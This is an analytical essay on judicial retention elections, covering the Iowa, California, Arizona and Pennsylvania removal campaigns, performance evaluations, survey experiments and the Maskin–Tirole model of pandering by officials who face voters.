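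Their views on *Varnum* remained unclear. In 2013 the court ruled for Melissa and Heather Gartner, a married couple whose daughter's birth certificate listed only Heather, her birth mother. Wiggins wrote the majority opinion, which applied *Varnum*. Zager did not take part. Mansfield and Waterman agreed with the outcome but declined to join the opinion, and Mansfield wrote one paragraph, in which his reasoning began with "if *Varnum* is the law".

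In *Retention Redux*, Pettys thinks it unlikely that the two justices were worried about voters, since they would not be on the ballot again until 2020. He suggests they may simply have doubted that *Varnum* was right. If so, the election had weakened the ruling's support on the court without putting the ruling in immediate danger.

Attempts to go further failed. Vander Plaats called on the four remaining justices to resign, but they ignored him. Five Republicans in the Iowa House filed impeachment resolutions in 2011, but Branstad and the Republican House leaders opposed impeachment. The House passed an amendment to ban same-sex marriage that year, but Michael Gronstal, the Democratic majority leader in the Senate, refused to bring it to a vote. Democrats had narrowly kept control of the Senate in 2010, so same-sex couples' right to marry in Iowa depended on a few legislative seats as well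 as on the court.

The slow amendment process also gave opinion time to change. In September 2009, 41 percent of Iowans favoured a constitutional ban and 40 percent opposed it. By February 2012, 38 percent favoured it and 56 percent opposed it. Hamilton had argued that constitutional limits should hold until a public mood passes. The mood in Iowa did pass, but only after a retention vote had taken place.

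### Wiggins in 2012

Vander Plaats ran a similar campaign against Wiggins in 2012, with another bus tour and television advertisement. Wiggins won by 680,284 votes to 567,024. Compared with 2010, votes against the targeted justices rose by only about 30,000, while votes for them rose by about 230,000.

Pettys gives several reasons. It was a presidential election year, which brought out more Democrats, and the justices' supporters no longer assumed they would win. The anti-retention side's two main groups spent about $470,000, roughly half what the campaign spent in 2010. One of its advisers thought advertising would cost less this time because everyone already knew the argument.

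The Iowa State Bar Association, which represents the state's lawyers, was also much better prepared in 2012. In 2010 it had waited to take a position until after a survey of its members, which came only in late September. This time it surveyed them in June and was defending the judges by August. When Vander Plaats's bus set off, the association sent its own bus after it, and most news reports covered both. A separate group spent more than $300,000 to get the judges' supporters to vote.

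The justices also became more accessible to the public. They held hearings around the state and, by Cady's estimate, spoke at forty or more high schools. Cady, by then chief justice, defended *Varnum* in public, including in a speech to the legislature. Wiggins refused to form a campaign committee, but he gave talks and wrote to newspapers. A supporter who heard him at a Rotary Club called him "a lousy public speaker".

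All these things changed at once, so Pettys cannot say how much each one mattered, but the rest of the ballot offers a clue. Branstad's three new justices also faced voters in 2012, and each received more than 74 percent. Wiggins was about 20 points behind these colleagues, who had not taken part in *Varnum*. The three justices removed in 2010 had also been about 20 points behind the average of the state's other judges.

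This suggests that Iowans punished Wiggins for the ruling in 2012 nearly as much as they had punished the three justices in 2010. He seems to have survived mainly because support for judges in general was higher, which fits the explanations about turnout and the bar association's work for all the judges on the ballot. The comparison is rough because the other judges in 2010 sat on lower courts, and Wiggins's blunt manner may have lost him votes for reasons unrelated to marriage.

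Only 63 percent of lawyers surveyed in 2012 rated Justice David Wiggins favourably, against an average of 90 percent for all the judges in the survey. In 2010, Ternus had received 72 percent, Baker 83 and Streit 84. Voters kept Wiggins even though lawyers had rated all three of the removed justices more highly. Lawyers are not neutral about judges, but these results do not look like the removal of unfit judges that the reformers had in mind.

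### No campaign in 2016

Cady, Appel and Hecht faced voters in 2016, and all three kept their seats. The US Supreme Court had legalised same-sex marriage nationwide in *Obergefell v. Hodges* in June 2015, so Iowa's courts could no longer decide the question. Removing Cady, who wrote *Varnum*, would only have punished him for the ruling.

The groups that had paid for the earlier campaigns had also lost interest. The National Organization for Marriage told a reporter it did not plan to intervene, and Vander Plaats's organisation was now raising money over transgender students' use of school bathrooms.

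Other rulings could have prompted a new removal campaign. In 2015 the court unanimously struck down a state ban on video consultations for abortions, and Vander Plaats's group condemned the ruling. In the spring of 2016, Iowa's secretary of state attacked judges who might let people with felony convictions vote, while a case on that subject was before the court. In June, Cady wrote a 4–3 decision that kept the existing restrictions. Bleeding Heartland, a progressive political site that had worried about a removal campaign, had found no sign of one by early September.

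The Gazette says removal efforts failed in 2012 and 2016 mainly because lawyers and others spoke up for the courts. That may explain part of the 2012 result, but in 2016 they apparently had very little opposition to answer.

### Lawful power or punishment

Vander Plaats argued that Iowans had only used the retention system as it existed. He was legally right, and voters who thought seven judges had taken a decision away from the legislature had no other quick way to object. Many people find it elitist to be told they may vote on judges but should ignore the most important thing those judges have done. *What Happened in Iowa?* (Pozen, 2011) describes the election as a milestone in turning judicial elections from sleepy affairs into meaningful contests.

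Lambda Legal (2011), the organisation that represented the couples, saw the vote as an act of spite. In its view, opponents attacked the justices because they knew they were unlikely to change the law, and they wanted to frighten other judges and discourage gay people from going to court. The result is consistent with the court's finding in *Varnum* that gay Iowans lacked the political power to protect themselves. Ternus has since said repeatedly that people who disliked the ruling should have asked their legislators to change the constitution.

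These two readings give mostly the same account of what happened. A vote can be lawful and still punish someone for protecting a minority, and the anti-retention campaign openly asked voters to hold the justices accountable for this one ruling. The readings differ on whether voters should have the power to do that.

The Iowa vote was a strange form of accountability, because a majority dismissed three officials without changing the policy that had angered it. The outcome was better for the protection of minorities than the headlines suggested, since the couples kept their right to marry. They kept it in large part because of staggered terms, the slow amendment process and Gronstal's control of the Senate. If all seven terms had ended in 2010, the same majority could have removed the whole court, and Branstad would have appointed every successor.

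## What voters know, and why some removal campaigns fail

Most voters hear nothing about most of the judges on their ballot, unlike the Iowans who removed three justices after hearing about one ruling for months. In November 2026, voters in Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix, had 57 questions about judges on their ballots: one about a supreme court justice, eight about appeals judges and 48 about trial judges. Stephen Richer, a former county recorder, gives this count in the Arizona Daily Star's *Arizona should get rid of judicial retention elections* and complains that hardly any voters are informed about the judges.

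In a contested race, someone who has never heard of the candidates can still vote by party or compare two people. A retention question allows neither, so voters can rely only on what they already know about the judge, which is often nothing or one ruling that made the news.

Many voters leave retention questions blank. In 2024, about 3.4 million Arizonans cast ballots, but only about 2.6 million voted on two state justices, even though an abortion ruling had made them unusually well known, according to KJZZ's *Arizona political groups ramp up efforts to remove sitting judges*. Nearly a quarter of voters skipped those questions. In Maricopa County, 2 million people voted for president, but only 1.2 million voted on the trial judges.

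People who do answer the retention question often seem to be voting on judges in general. KBIA reports that in Missouri in 2026, one supreme court judge and four appeals judges all received between 62.8 and 67.6 percent, although Democratic governors had appointed three of them and a Republican governor the other two. The same day, Florida appeals judge Bronwyn Miller won more than 60 percent with a misconduct case against her still open. According to The Florida Trib, a disciplinary panel had accused her of trying to influence how prosecutors handled a death penalty case she had once prosecuted. It is at least as likely that few voters knew about the accusation as that they gave her the benefit of the doubt.

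Heavy spending doesn't always leave voters well informed. In *How Pennsylvania voters reacted to big national spending on judicial retention*, Walker spoke to people at polling places in 2025, after both parties had spent millions on three supreme court seats. Few could discuss a specific ruling. One man voted against some of the judges because they had served a long time, and another voter was frustrated at not knowing the judges' parties. Walker reports only a few conversations, so these answers may not represent voters generally.

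### How Arizona grades its judges

Several states try to inform voters before a retention election by publishing performance evaluations, which are reviews of judges by an official body or a bar association. In Arizona, the Commission on Judicial Performance Review, a body of lawyers and other citizens that dates from 1992, conducts these evaluations.

The commission first surveys litigants, witnesses, victims, jurors, court staff and lawyers who have dealt with the judge in court (Arizona Capitol Times, 2025). The standards in the Arizona Supreme Court's *Rule 5* include knowledge of the law, clear communication, a respectful temperament and the ability to run a courtroom efficiently. A judge can do well on all of these and still issue rulings that most voters hate.

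Next, the commission asks the public for comments. In October 2025, more than a year before the vote, the Arizona Commission on Judicial Performance Review (2025) published a list of judges due to face voters, including Anni Hill Foster of the Court of Appeals, and invited comments on them. Commissioners also look at disciplinary records, recordings of hearings, written decisions and statistics on how judges manage their cases. The judges complete a self-evaluation, according to IAALS, a legal research institute at the University of Denver.

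The commissioners then vote in public on whether each judge "meets" or "does not meet" the standards. The Arizona Supreme Court's *Ariz. R. P. Jud. Perfor. Rev. 6* limits what they may consider and excludes court employees' survey answers, even though the commission collects them. The verdict and the survey results go into the official voter pamphlet.

A 2012 entry that the Arizona Secretary of State has kept online is an example of the information voters get. All 30 commissioners voted that appeals judge Margaret Downie met the standards. The commission had sent surveys about her to 837 lawyers, and 184 (22 percent) replied. Richer thinks people with a grievance are the most eager to answer such surveys, and that activists then pick out the worst comments. The low response rate leaves plenty of room for skewed answers, though it doesn't prove that they are skewed.

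A bigger problem for voters is that nearly everybody passes. In 2026 all 82 judges on the ballot across the state met the standards, as Arizona Agenda, a political newsletter, pointed out with some scepticism. The verdict therefore didn't help voters tell one judge from another. Arizona Capitol Times had counted 89 judges due for retention a year earlier, so a few weak ones may have left before anyone graded them in public. Another possibility is that the nominating commissions choose good judges.

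### Do voters follow the grades?

The three Arizona judges who lost in 2026 had all met the performance standards. In 2022, only one of 72 judges failed to meet them, according to KJZZ's *1 Arizona judge on the November ballot didn't meet performance standards* (2022), but Maricopa voters removed three, so at least two of those three must have passed. After that election, the commission began approving judges in a single motion, with the option of pulling one out for a separate vote.

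A negative evaluation can strongly affect a retention vote. In September 2026, the Alaska Judicial Council urged voters to remove two judges in the town of Kenai, the first time since 2014 that it had recommended against anyone. It found that Kelly Lawson had been impatient and discourteous with court staff, and that Martin Fallon had signed statements that let him collect his pay even though he had missed a legal deadline for deciding a case. KNBA's *Alaska voters fire two Kenai judges, following judicial council's recommendation* (2026) reported the day after the election that Lawson was losing by 16 points and Fallon by 18. The Utah judge who trailed after a negative evaluation fits the same pattern.

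In Nebraska, by contrast, a judge whom lawyers rejected was running well ahead of one they had endorsed, though in a different county. The state bar's poll recommended keeping all but one of 48 judges. The exception was Cindy Volkmer, a district judge who had only 38.5 percent support among lawyers but 75 percent of the vote. Marlon Polk in Omaha, whom the poll did recommend, had the closest race in the state, with 56 percent in the count that Wendling reported.

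This might be because Alaska's council, an official body, told people to vote no and gave concrete reasons, while Nebraska voters had a percentage from a bar association poll that could have come from as few as 13 replies. Voters seem more likely to act on a rare, plain warning than on a low score, but there are too few warnings for anyone to be confident of this. Law Week Colorado's *Judicial performance evaluations released* calls it uncommon for even three Colorado judges to fail, as happened in 2026. A failing judge has usually also done something that would look bad in a news report, so it is hard to know whether voters are reacting to the failed evaluation or to the conduct behind it.

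### Four campaigns

Organised opponents can give voters a reason to remember a judge's name, which an evaluation rarely does. Four campaigns had very different results.

| Campaign | Main complaint | Money against the judges | Money for the judges | Yes vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California 1986, three justices | Overturned death sentences | About $10 million | About $4 million | 34, 40 and 43 percent |
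| Arizona 2024, two justices | Revived an 1864 abortion ban | $17,477 raised by the main committee, plus partners' spending | At least $325,000 | 58 and 59 percent |
| Pennsylvania 2025, three justices | Election and redistricting rulings | About $3 million | Over $13 million | At least 64 percent each |
| Arizona 2026, three lower-court judges | Different on each side | No reliable total | No reliable total | 49 to 50 percent |

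California's campaign concerned the death penalty, a hot-button issue, meaning one on which a single ruling can decide how people vote on a judge. Opponents had many rulings to cite. Chief Justice Rose Bird had voted to overturn the death sentence in 61 out of 61 cases, a record that her opponents called her "box score" and that voters could understand without knowing any law. Cruz Reynoso had done so in 46 of 47 cases and Joseph Grodin in 40 of 45.

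The campaign started two years before the vote. The Los Angeles Times' *Voters Repudiate 3 of Court's Liberal Justices* reports that it sent letters to an estimated 6 million Californians and that about 150,000 people replied with donations of $100 or less. A second group recruited relatives of crime victims. In its best-known television advertisement, the mother of a murdered 12-year-old girl appeared beside her daughter's picture and asked voters to defeat the justices who had overturned the killer's sentence. Governor George Deukmejian, who was running for re-election and would name any replacements, attacked Bird at almost every stop.

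The justices defended themselves badly. Advisers suggested a joint campaign for judicial independence, but Bird insisted on running her own and left Grodin and Reynoso to campaign without her. She hired and dropped three consultants and made only two speeches between May and September. In the last days of the campaign, Grodin and Reynoso tried to distance themselves from her.

Almost everyone who voted also voted on whether to keep Bird. The Los Angeles Times' *FINAL RESULTS* lists 6.99 million votes on her question, compared with 7.12 million for the two main candidates for governor. Over a million fewer people voted on Malcolm Lucas, one of three other justices on the ballot who faced no organised opposition. Those three won between 74 and 79 percent of the vote.

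The gap cannot be attributed entirely to the campaign, because opponents picked the justices whose records were easiest to attack. Bird was also in trouble before most of the advertising. She was behind in a poll in February 1985, and three-quarters of likely voters told the Los Angeles Times (1986) that they had made up their minds about her before Labor Day. Supporters of the justices disagreed afterwards about the cause. Warren Christopher, a prominent lawyer, told the Los Angeles Times (1986) that it was "a death penalty election" and nothing could have changed the result, while Grodin's supporters blamed Bird's behaviour.

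Arizona justices Clint Bolick and Kathryn King faced a removal campaign in 2024 over an equally famous ruling. They had joined a decision that allowed the state to enforce a near-total abortion ban from 1864, before Arizona became a state. Opponents put up yard signs and made abortion the centre of their case. The committee that led the effort raised very little, although it worked with other groups whose spending is harder to trace. *Justices fend off removal, voters keep power over the bench* (Riley, 2024) reports that the justices' defenders got $325,000 from two donors alone. The defenders warned that Governor Katie Hobbs, a Democrat, would appoint two liberal replacements.

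Arizonans approved an abortion-rights measure in the same election, so voters who disliked the ruling could undo its effect without removing anyone. Cathy Sigmon, who founded a progressive guide to the retention ballot called Gavel Watch, had another explanation. She said people very often don't see the connection between judges and the policies they care about.

In Pennsylvania the following year, spending on advertisements and mailers passed $16 million, and Democrats and their allies, who supported the justices, outspent Republicans four to one, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *All three Pa. Supreme Court justices are retained* (2025). Fortune put the total far above that of any earlier retention election, which is hard to reconcile with California's 1986 election, where the two sides raised about $14 million before adjusting for inflation.

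Pennsylvania justices Christine Donohue, Kevin Dougherty and David Wecht also campaigned, which Iowa's justices had refused to do in 2010. The three went to fundraisers, appeared in advertisements and knocked on doors, while protesting that the election should not be political. Their supporters talked about abortion rights and Donald Trump. Republicans complained about several rulings on elections and redistricting, but none was as simple as Rose Bird's record of voting to overturn the death sentence in 61 out of 61 cases. Trump did not ask his supporters to vote no until two days before the election.

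Russell Nigro, the only Pennsylvania justice to lose a retention election since the system began in 1968, lost in 2005, when voters were angry with the state government in general. The Philadelphia Inquirer says his rulings had nothing to do with his defeat.

### Arizona in 2026

The three Arizona judges who lost in 2026 all had opponents in both parties. No famous ruling counted against them, and they faced no campaign as large as California's.

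Foster had made enemies on the right with her election rulings and on the left by working for a Republican governor. Trial judge Julie Mata had ruled for the Republican legislature in several disputes over ballot measures, and progressive groups held this against her. Despite those rulings, the county Republican committee also told its voters to reject her, without saying why. Street signs listed her among the "bad judges" and, according to Richer, falsely stated that she had failed her ratings. The campaign against the third judge, Michael Rassas, came closest to being about competence. He had passed his evaluation, but Democratic-leaning groups pointed to his low survey scores, and a local Republican group listed three of his family-law decisions that a higher court had overturned.

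Foster, Mata and Rassas all lost narrowly. Foster lost by 4,222 votes, with 525,834 against and 521,612 for (Arizona Daily Star, 2026). Mata received 48.7 percent, down from 75.8 percent in 2022, and Rassas received 49.4 percent, down from 69.5. About a third of Maricopa voters, more than a hundred times the margin, skipped the question on Foster.

The removals held after the full count. KJZZ's *Maricopa County Board of Supervisors certifies 2026 election results* (2026) reports that Maricopa posted its final results within eight days. KJZZ's *Arizona’s leaders certify midterm results. Counties don't claim fraud* (2026) reports that the state certified its results on November 23 without any county disputing them. Arizona automatically recounts races decided by half a point or less. Foster lost by 0.4 points, but the recount the county's elections director announced was for a legislative seat.

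Republican groups may regret their part in this. Hobbs won re-election by 13 points, so a Democrat will replace three judges a Republican governor appointed. Polls had pointed to a Hobbs win for months.

Chief Justice Ann Timmer called the removals "devastating" and said some of the judges had not even known about the campaigns against them. She also said sitting judges had told her they regretted taking the job. Her main worry is that good lawyers will not leave their practices for temporary posts, a concern Hamilton also raised.

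### What seems to make the difference

Money doesn't explain these results by itself. The side with more money won in California and Pennsylvania, but the campaign against the three judges who lost in Arizona in 2026 relied mostly on voter guides and signs. A majority's dislike of a ruling isn't enough to remove a judge either. If it were, Bolick and King would probably have lost.

An Arizona justice whom nobody opposes gets over 70 percent of the vote, so opponents have to turn more than 20 percent of voters against a justice to remove one. In 2022, Gavel Watch opposed Justice William Montgomery but not the two other justices on the ballot. He received 55.5 percent, and they received about 71. Bolick and King finished roughly as far below the usual level as Montgomery did. Iowa's targeted justices finished as far below it or slightly further, and whether they kept their seats depended on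 how well other judges did that year.

Suppose a judge would normally get 72 percent of the vote, with half of those votes from each party. If critics turn a third of the yes voters in one party, the judge falls to 60 percent and stays. If critics in the other party also turn a third of its yes voters, the judge falls to 48 percent and loses. These numbers are hypothetical, but they come close to Arizona's results in 2024 and 2026. The example would also fit California, where support for the death penalty was so broad that one campaign could reach voters in both parties.

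The 2026 results are weaker evidence than they appear that opposition from both sides endangers a judge. The Maricopa Republican committee opposed 24 judges, and a progressive group called Arizona Judge Watch opposed 37 across the state. Some of the judges who survived were probably opposed by both sides, and without knowing how many, nobody can say how much that adds to the risk of removal. Signs alone were clearly not enough to remove a judge. KJZZ's *Arizona chief justice calls for reforms after voters remove 3 judges* (2026) shows a sign picturing a group of judges to reject, all of whom kept their seats.

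Other explanations fit the same four campaigns. Bird's opponents had two years, while those in Arizona in 2024 had about seven months. California's justices campaigned separately, while Pennsylvania's had a party's support. Arizonans could vote on abortion directly, but Californians had no separate ballot question about Bird's death penalty record. Eleven judges faced voters in these campaigns, but outcomes for judges on the same ballot are linked, so there are only four independent results to explain and at least as many plausible causes. These campaigns also attracted attention, and looking only at them leaves out judges whose opponents considered the odds and gave up.

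Supreme court results elsewhere in 2026 are inconclusive. Carlos Muñiz of Florida, whose court had let a six-week abortion ban take effect in 2024, received the lowest reported statewide share, 57.7 percent. He kept his seat with a share very close to what Bolick and King received after their own abortion ruling.

### What voters say when someone explains the ruling

Voters might be more forgiving of an unpopular ruling if they knew how the judges had reached it. Kim tested this in *The Elected Judge* with three experiments on 1,442 American adults in June 2024. Each person read one invented news article about a state supreme court. In every version, a law had wide public support, but the justices had privately concluded that it violated the state constitution. The article reminded readers that the justices had a duty to interpret the constitution impartially, and that striking down the law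 would defy the people who had elected them.

Readers were randomly assigned to read that the justices then struck the law down, changed their votes and upheld it, dismissed the case on procedural grounds, or struck it down in a narrow ruling that left most of its effects in place. Readers in the first experiment weren't told what the law was about. The second experiment concerned an election map that favoured Republicans, and the third a map that favoured Democrats.

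Kim then scored each person's approval from 0 to 100 by combining three answers: whether they would support re-electing the justices, how well they thought the court was doing its job, and how they felt about the decision.

| What the justices did | Unnamed law | Republican map | Democratic map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Struck it down | 60.5 | 69.4 | 61.5 |
| Changed their votes and upheld it | 37.9 | 34.5 | 42.9 |
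| Dismissed the case | 36.8 | 37.2 | 42.0 |
| Struck it down narrowly | 59.2 | 66.3 | 60.4 |

Justices who gave in to public opinion lost 18 to 35 points, and even strong partisans did not reward them. Conservatives approved of justices who threw out the Republican map at least as much as they approved of justices who dropped their own legal view to save it. Liberals responded the same way to the Democratic map. People rated the importance of principled legal analysis in a judge at 85 out of 100, and attention to public opinion at 36.

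Many voters explained in their own words that judges are there to apply the constitution, and that people who dislike the result can amend it. This is roughly Hamilton's position, although these voters also get to vote on judges. Arizonans acted consistently with this view in 2024, when they changed the abortion law and kept the justices.

Kim concludes that judges have less to fear from voters than they think, partly because voters are not paying attention. A search of news sites and social media for the two years after the US Supreme Court ended the federal right to abortion found 41,116 items about judicial elections. Only one of the contests for the 86 state supreme court seats up for election drew wide interest, a 2023 Wisconsin race between two candidates.

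The experiments are convincing evidence that people dislike judges who rule against their own view of the law. But real campaigns are mostly about whether the judges followed the law at all, and the experiments leave that argument out. Kim's respondents knew for certain that the justices sincerely thought the law unconstitutional, because they read it in the article. In Iowa, opponents said that the justices had made the law up. A voter who believes that will think the justices abandoned the constitution, and can vote them out in good conscience for the same reasons that Kim's respondents gave.

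An earlier experiment by Charles Crabtree and Michael Nelson is in some ways closer to what voters experience. It did not tell participants that upholding the law would mean abandoning an honest legal conclusion, and they approved less of judges who struck a law down. Kim objects that this leaves out the dilemma a judge faces, which is true, but voters normally don't see that dilemma either. They see the ruling and sometimes an advertisement about it. An AI guardian's defenders would have the same difficulty, because they would need voters to believe their account of why it had blocked something popular.

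Bird tried something like Kim's message in 1986. In the last weeks of the campaign, she ran television advertisements about the need for judges who can make unpopular decisions under political pressure, and she bought nearly as much airtime as her opponents. Their advertisements featured the mother of a murdered girl, and most people had already made up their minds about Bird by then.

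## How the prospect of a vote changes judges' rulings

Hamilton predicted that judges who depended on voters would rule to please them. That would do little harm if voters were usually right about the cases, and it might help if the judges were usually wrong. In *The Politician and the Judge*, the economists Maskin and Tirole (2004) used a mathematical model to weigh these possibilities under three arrangements: the public decides an issue itself, an official decides and then faces the voters, or an official decides and nobody can remove her. They call the official who faces voters a politician and the other one a judge, so a state justice with a retention vote ahead is a politician in their terms.

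### Two decisions and two motives

In each of two periods, an official chooses between two actions. One of them is right, which in the basic model means that voters would choose it if they knew all the facts. Voters don't know all the facts, but they believe that one action, the popular action, is more likely to be right. Its chance of being right is p, which is at least one half. Maskin and Tirole expect p to be higher on familiar questions, such as those about basic values, and lower on technical ones.

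The official knows which action is right. With probability π, also at least one half, she is congruent, meaning she wants what fully informed voters would want. Otherwise she always prefers the wrong action, perhaps because she favours some interest group. Voters cannot see whether she is congruent.

In Maskin and Tirole's two-period model, an official wants to make the decision she prefers and also to stay in office. They define δ as the value to her of holding office in the second period divided by the value of getting her way in the first. If δ is above 1, her office motive is strong and she will give up her preferred decision to keep the job, but if δ is below 1, she won't. Nobody faces an election after the second period, so every official does as she likes in that period.

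Suppose voters learn nothing before the election about whether the first decision was right. If the public makes both decisions itself, it picks the popular action each time, and the expected number of right decisions is 2p. An official whom voters cannot remove follows her own preference both times, and the expected number is 2π.

An official with a strong office motive chooses the popular action in the first period whatever she believes, and is right with probability p. Both kinds of official do this, so voters learn nothing about her from her choice and have no reason to prefer keeping her or replacing her. Maskin and Tirole resolve this by assuming that a few officials care little about office. The popular choice then becomes slight evidence of congruence, and voters keep whoever makes it. In the second period she is right with probability π, for a total of p + π. The public deciding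 both times would score 2p, and an irremovable official would score 2π. Since p + π always falls between these, one of the two would do at least as well.

An official with a weak office motive follows her preference from the start. A congruent official picks the popular action with probability p, and a noncongruent one only with probability 1 − p, so voters now learn something from the choice. They keep her if she chose the popular action. Otherwise, they replace her with someone from the same pool, who is congruent with probability π. The voters' expected payoff over the two periods is π[1 + π + 2p(1 − π)].

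With p = 0.6 and π = 0.8, the totals are as follows.

| Who decides | Formula | Expected right decisions out of two |
|---|---|---|
| The public | 2p | 1.2 |
| An official nobody can remove | 2π | 1.6 |
| An official up for re-election, strong office motive | p + π | 1.4 |
| An official up for re-election, weak office motive | π[1 + π + 2p(1 − π)] | about 1.63 |

Of 100 officials with weak office motives in the last row, 80 are congruent, and all 80 decide correctly in the first period. The popular action is right 60 percent of the time, so 48 of them choose it. Eight of the 20 noncongruent officials also choose it, for the wrong reasons. Voters keep these 56 and dismiss the other 44, although 32 of the 44 were congruent and had decided correctly. The election still helps a little, because the 44 replacements include about 35 congruent officials, slightly more than the 32 who left.

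Even when elections work as intended, nearly three-quarters of the officials whom voters remove had made the right decision. Elections then improve on permanent tenure by only 0.03 of a decision, but they do worse by 0.2 when officials have a strong office motive. If officials' motives varied and voters could not see them, permanent tenure would be better once more than about one official in seven cared mainly about keeping the job.

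These numbers favor judges because officials in the example are much more reliable than the public. If the public were right nine times in ten, it would do better to decide for itself. But the model fits retention elections fairly well in one respect, because in both, voters who dismiss an official cannot choose the replacement.

Maskin and Tirole add that an official is less likely to pander on a decision she cares about deeply, such as whether to go to war, because getting it right matters more to her than keeping her job. This may partly explain why all seven Iowa justices signed an unpopular ruling in 2009. Elections also give officials less reason to study difficult questions. Research is useful to an official who shares the public's interests mainly when it shows that the unpopular action is right, and acting on that finding could end her career. Maskin and Tirole conclude that highly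 technical decisions should go to officials who don't face voters.

### When voters find out who was right

Elections look much better if voters may learn before they vote whether the official's first decision was right. Let q be the probability that they do, and suppose the official values staying in office twice as much as getting her way, so that δ = 2.

If q is above one half, every official makes the right decision in the first period, because even noncongruent officials fear exposure. Maskin and Tirole call this forward-looking pandering, because the official tries to please the better-informed voters of the future. The expected total is 1 + π, or 1.8 in the example, which is more than under permanent tenure. If q is between one quarter and one half, noncongruent officials decide correctly only some of the time, and the expected total is at least 1.64. Below one quarter, officials may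 also return to following present opinion, which yields 1.4. The cut-offs depend on δ, and the more an official cares about her job, the smaller the risk of exposure needed to make her decide correctly.

Courts are probably at the low end of this range on constitutional questions. It is harder for voters to tell whether a court read an equality clause correctly than whether a bridge stands up. People may never agree about the clause, and if they do, it can take longer than a judicial term. In Iowa, three justices lost their retention votes in 2010, and by 2012 public opinion on a same-sex marriage ban had moved clearly towards the court's side.

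Maskin and Tirole suggest that independent evaluators can make voters more likely to learn, before they vote, whether an official's decision was right, provided that the evaluators don't face voters themselves and so have no reason to pander. Arizona's performance commission resembles such a body, but its grades don't tell voters whether a judge was right to strike down a popular law.

### Majorities that gain at a minority's expense

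The basic model assumes that the right action is whatever informed voters would want, so a majority can be mistaken but not unjust. Maskin and Tirole drop this assumption in a second version, where the majority knows which action is best for itself and the minority knows that it would be better off with the other one. With probability x, the majority's choice is also best for society. Otherwise, it harms the minority by more than the majority gains.

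Officials come in three types. Some always side with the majority, some always side with the minority, and some weigh both groups' interests and do what is best overall. The majority controls the election and dismisses any official who decides against it.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the majority's choice brings society a benefit of 1 when the majority should prevail and a loss of 3 when it shouldn't. Suppose also that 40 percent of officials always side with the majority, 20 percent always side with the minority and 40 percent weigh both. The table gives the expected benefit to society over two decisions.

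| Who decides | Majority should prevail in 60 percent of cases | Majority should prevail in 80 percent of cases |
|---|---|---|
| The public | −1.2 | 0.4 |
| An official nobody can remove | 0 | 0.8 |
| Official up for re-election, strong office motive | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| Official up for re-election, weak office motive | −0.1 | 0.85 |

Maskin and Tirole's general result is that an official whom nobody can remove does best when oppression is fairly likely. When it is less likely, an election can do slightly better, provided that officials don't pander. When it is very unlikely, the public might as well decide for itself.

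The bottom row matters most for courts, because its officials decide as they see fit, without fear of anyone. Elections still do harm in the first column, where voters remove fair-minded officials who were right to side with the minority and keep those who always back the majority. A court could therefore lose its ability to protect minorities even if no judge ever panders.

Maskin and Tirole read the US Constitution as a way of sorting decisions by the risk to minorities. On their reading, disputes over constitutional guarantees go to federal judges with life tenure because such disputes suggest that a minority may be in danger, while most other questions stay with elected politicians. States with retention elections send their constitutional disputes to judges whom voters can later remove. Permanent tenure isn't enough by itself to protect minorities, though. If nearly all potential officials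 sided with the majority, one who couldn't be removed would usually do the same.

### Abortion rulings

Political scientists have mostly studied how much real judges want to keep their jobs by comparing rulings with public opinion. In *Judicial Independence and Retention Elections*, Canes-Wrone, Clark and Park (2010) examined state supreme court rulings on abortion from 1980 to 2006. They compared 360 votes, cast by justices in 59 cases in states with retention elections, with 388 votes from states where justices face challengers but the ballot doesn't list parties, and 532 from states with ordinary partisan elections.

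A vote counted as pro-life if it made a legal abortion harder to obtain. The researchers used national polls to measure opinion in each state, subtracting the share of people who wanted abortion generally available from the share who wanted tighter limits or a ban. They also accounted for each justice's party, the type of case and some of its facts.

Judges in retention states were 8 to 10 percentage points more likely to cast a pro-life vote when the gap between the pro-life and pro-choice shares of public opinion was ten points more favorable to the pro-life side. This is a large effect, since the gap moves ten points when only five people in a hundred change sides. The effect was about as large in nonpartisan contests. The researchers found no clear effect of opinion in partisan elections, which reformers had considered the worst for judicial independence.

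The opinion figures barely change over time, so the study mostly compares states with each other. Justices in conservative states may themselves be conservative in ways that party membership does not capture, but that should have produced the same pattern in the states with partisan elections, and it didn't. However, most of those states were in the South, so opinion may have varied too little among them for an effect to show. Tennessee allows a comparison within one state because it replaced partisan elections with retention elections in 1994. Canes-Wrone and colleagues report that opinion mattered significantly more there afterwards.

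Justices were no more responsive when their own election was near. This counts somewhat against explaining their behavior simply by fear of losing, although a justice who expects opponents to search her whole record has reason to be careful throughout her term.

### How a missing party label adds to the pressure

Canes-Wrone and colleagues attribute the difference between systems to what voters see on the ballot. A conservative voter may hear that a judge overturned a death sentence. If the ballot lists the judge as a Republican, the voter may reasonably give that label more weight than the one ruling and decide that the judge is still tougher on crime than a Democratic opponent would be.

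A retention ballot gives voters nothing to weigh against a ruling they dislike, so they may well vote the judge out and take a chance on an unknown replacement. A judge who expects this has a reason to avoid unpopular votes on any hot-button issue, even if nobody has yet organised against her. The reformers removed party labels to keep politics away from the courts, but this may have put judges at greater risk of losing their seats over a famous ruling.

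Judges can also lose their seats over a ruling that the people paying for the campaign don't care about. In 2004 the coal executive Don Blankenship paid for advertisements against Warren McGraw, a West Virginia justice. Blankenship objected to McGraw's rulings against companies, but the advertisements were about a ruling in a child molestation case. McGraw lost. West Virginia held partisan elections at the time, so a party label doesn't reliably protect a judge from such a campaign.

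### Death sentences before and after Rose Bird

Death sentences allow a better test, because they go to the state's highest court automatically and the justices cannot choose which ones to review. Canes-Wrone, Clark and Kelly (2014), in *Judicial Selection and Death Penalty Decisions*, collected 12,777 justices' votes in 2,078 such cases from 1980 to 2006. Most people supported the death penalty in every state and year where a case arose, so upholding the sentence was always the popular choice. Justices voted to uphold it 73 percent of the time.

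Some states changed how they chose their judges during this period, and some justices served under both systems. Comparing each justice's rulings under the two systems rules out the possibility that one system attracts tougher people. For the years after 1986, this comparison suggests that moving from partisan to retention elections made a justice about 17 points more likely to uphold a death sentence where the public was narrowly in favour. Two other methods gave estimates of 21 and 27 points. The estimated effect of moving to nonpartisan elections was larger, at 35 to 45 points.

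The result for retention elections is the less certain of the two. Tennessee was the only state in the data that switched to retention elections after 1986, so the comparison of the same justices before and after a switch relies on one state. The estimate is also not statistically significant in some versions of the analysis. Where support for the death penalty was very high, justices in states with partisan elections were more likely to uphold death sentences than justices in states with retention elections.

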